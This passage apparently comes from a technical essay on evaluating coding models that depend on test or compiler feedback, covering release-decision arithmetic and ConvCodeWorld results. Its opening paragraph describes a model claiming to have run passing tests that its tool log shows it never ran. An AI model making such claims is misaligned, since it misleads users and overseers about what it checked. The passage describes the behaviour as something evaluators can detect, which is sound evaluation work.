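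An evaluator can find claims of checks that never happened by comparing the model's text with its tool-call log. If the model writes "I ran the tests and they pass" and the log shows no such call, it has told the user something false, whatever that implies about its accuracy. Such claims are weaker evidence that the model depends on training-time feedback, because the agents studied by Liu, He and colleagues succeeded just as often once most of their references to absent skill notes were gone.

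### Deciding on a release

The right choice depends on how many users will have feedback, which a developer may not know. In the example with 400 problems, the model trained with feedback is 15 points better than the control when feedback is present and 8 points worse when it is absent. If a share s of requests comes with feedback, that model gives more correct answers when

15s > 8(1 − s),

or when s is above about 35%. The withdrawal harm could be anything from 1 to 15 points, which puts the threshold anywhere from 6% to 50%, even if the 15-point advantage is exact. A developer who expects 80% of requests to come with feedback can choose this model without measuring the harm more precisely. One who expects 30% needs a larger test.

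Counting correct answers also gives every error the same weight. But an error can do more harm when the user has no tests to reveal it, because they may use the faulty program. If an error without feedback does twice as much harm as one with feedback, the threshold rises from 35% to 52%.

Users may also give a model kinds of feedback it did not train with. *ConvCodeWorld* (Han, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested coding models with nine combinations of compiler messages, test results and written comments. One 33-billion-parameter model had trained on complete test results with novice-level comments. Without feedback, it solved 41.6% of problems, the same share as its starting model. With the combination it had trained on, it solved 57.2% within ten turns, and the starting model solved 56.6%. But with expert comments and no test results, it did worse than the starting model, solving 81.4% against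 85.4%. A test that only removed the feedback would have missed this loss, although the models are old and there was no matched control.

If one model is better with feedback and the other without it, the developer can release both and choose between them based on whether a request comes with tests. If the developer does not know how many requests will come with tests, it can publish accuracy with and without feedback, so that companies building on the model can estimate how well it will work for them. The developer can also reduce the uncertainty by running a checker as part of the product, but must then repeat the ablation with that checker, because it may be weaker than the one used in training.
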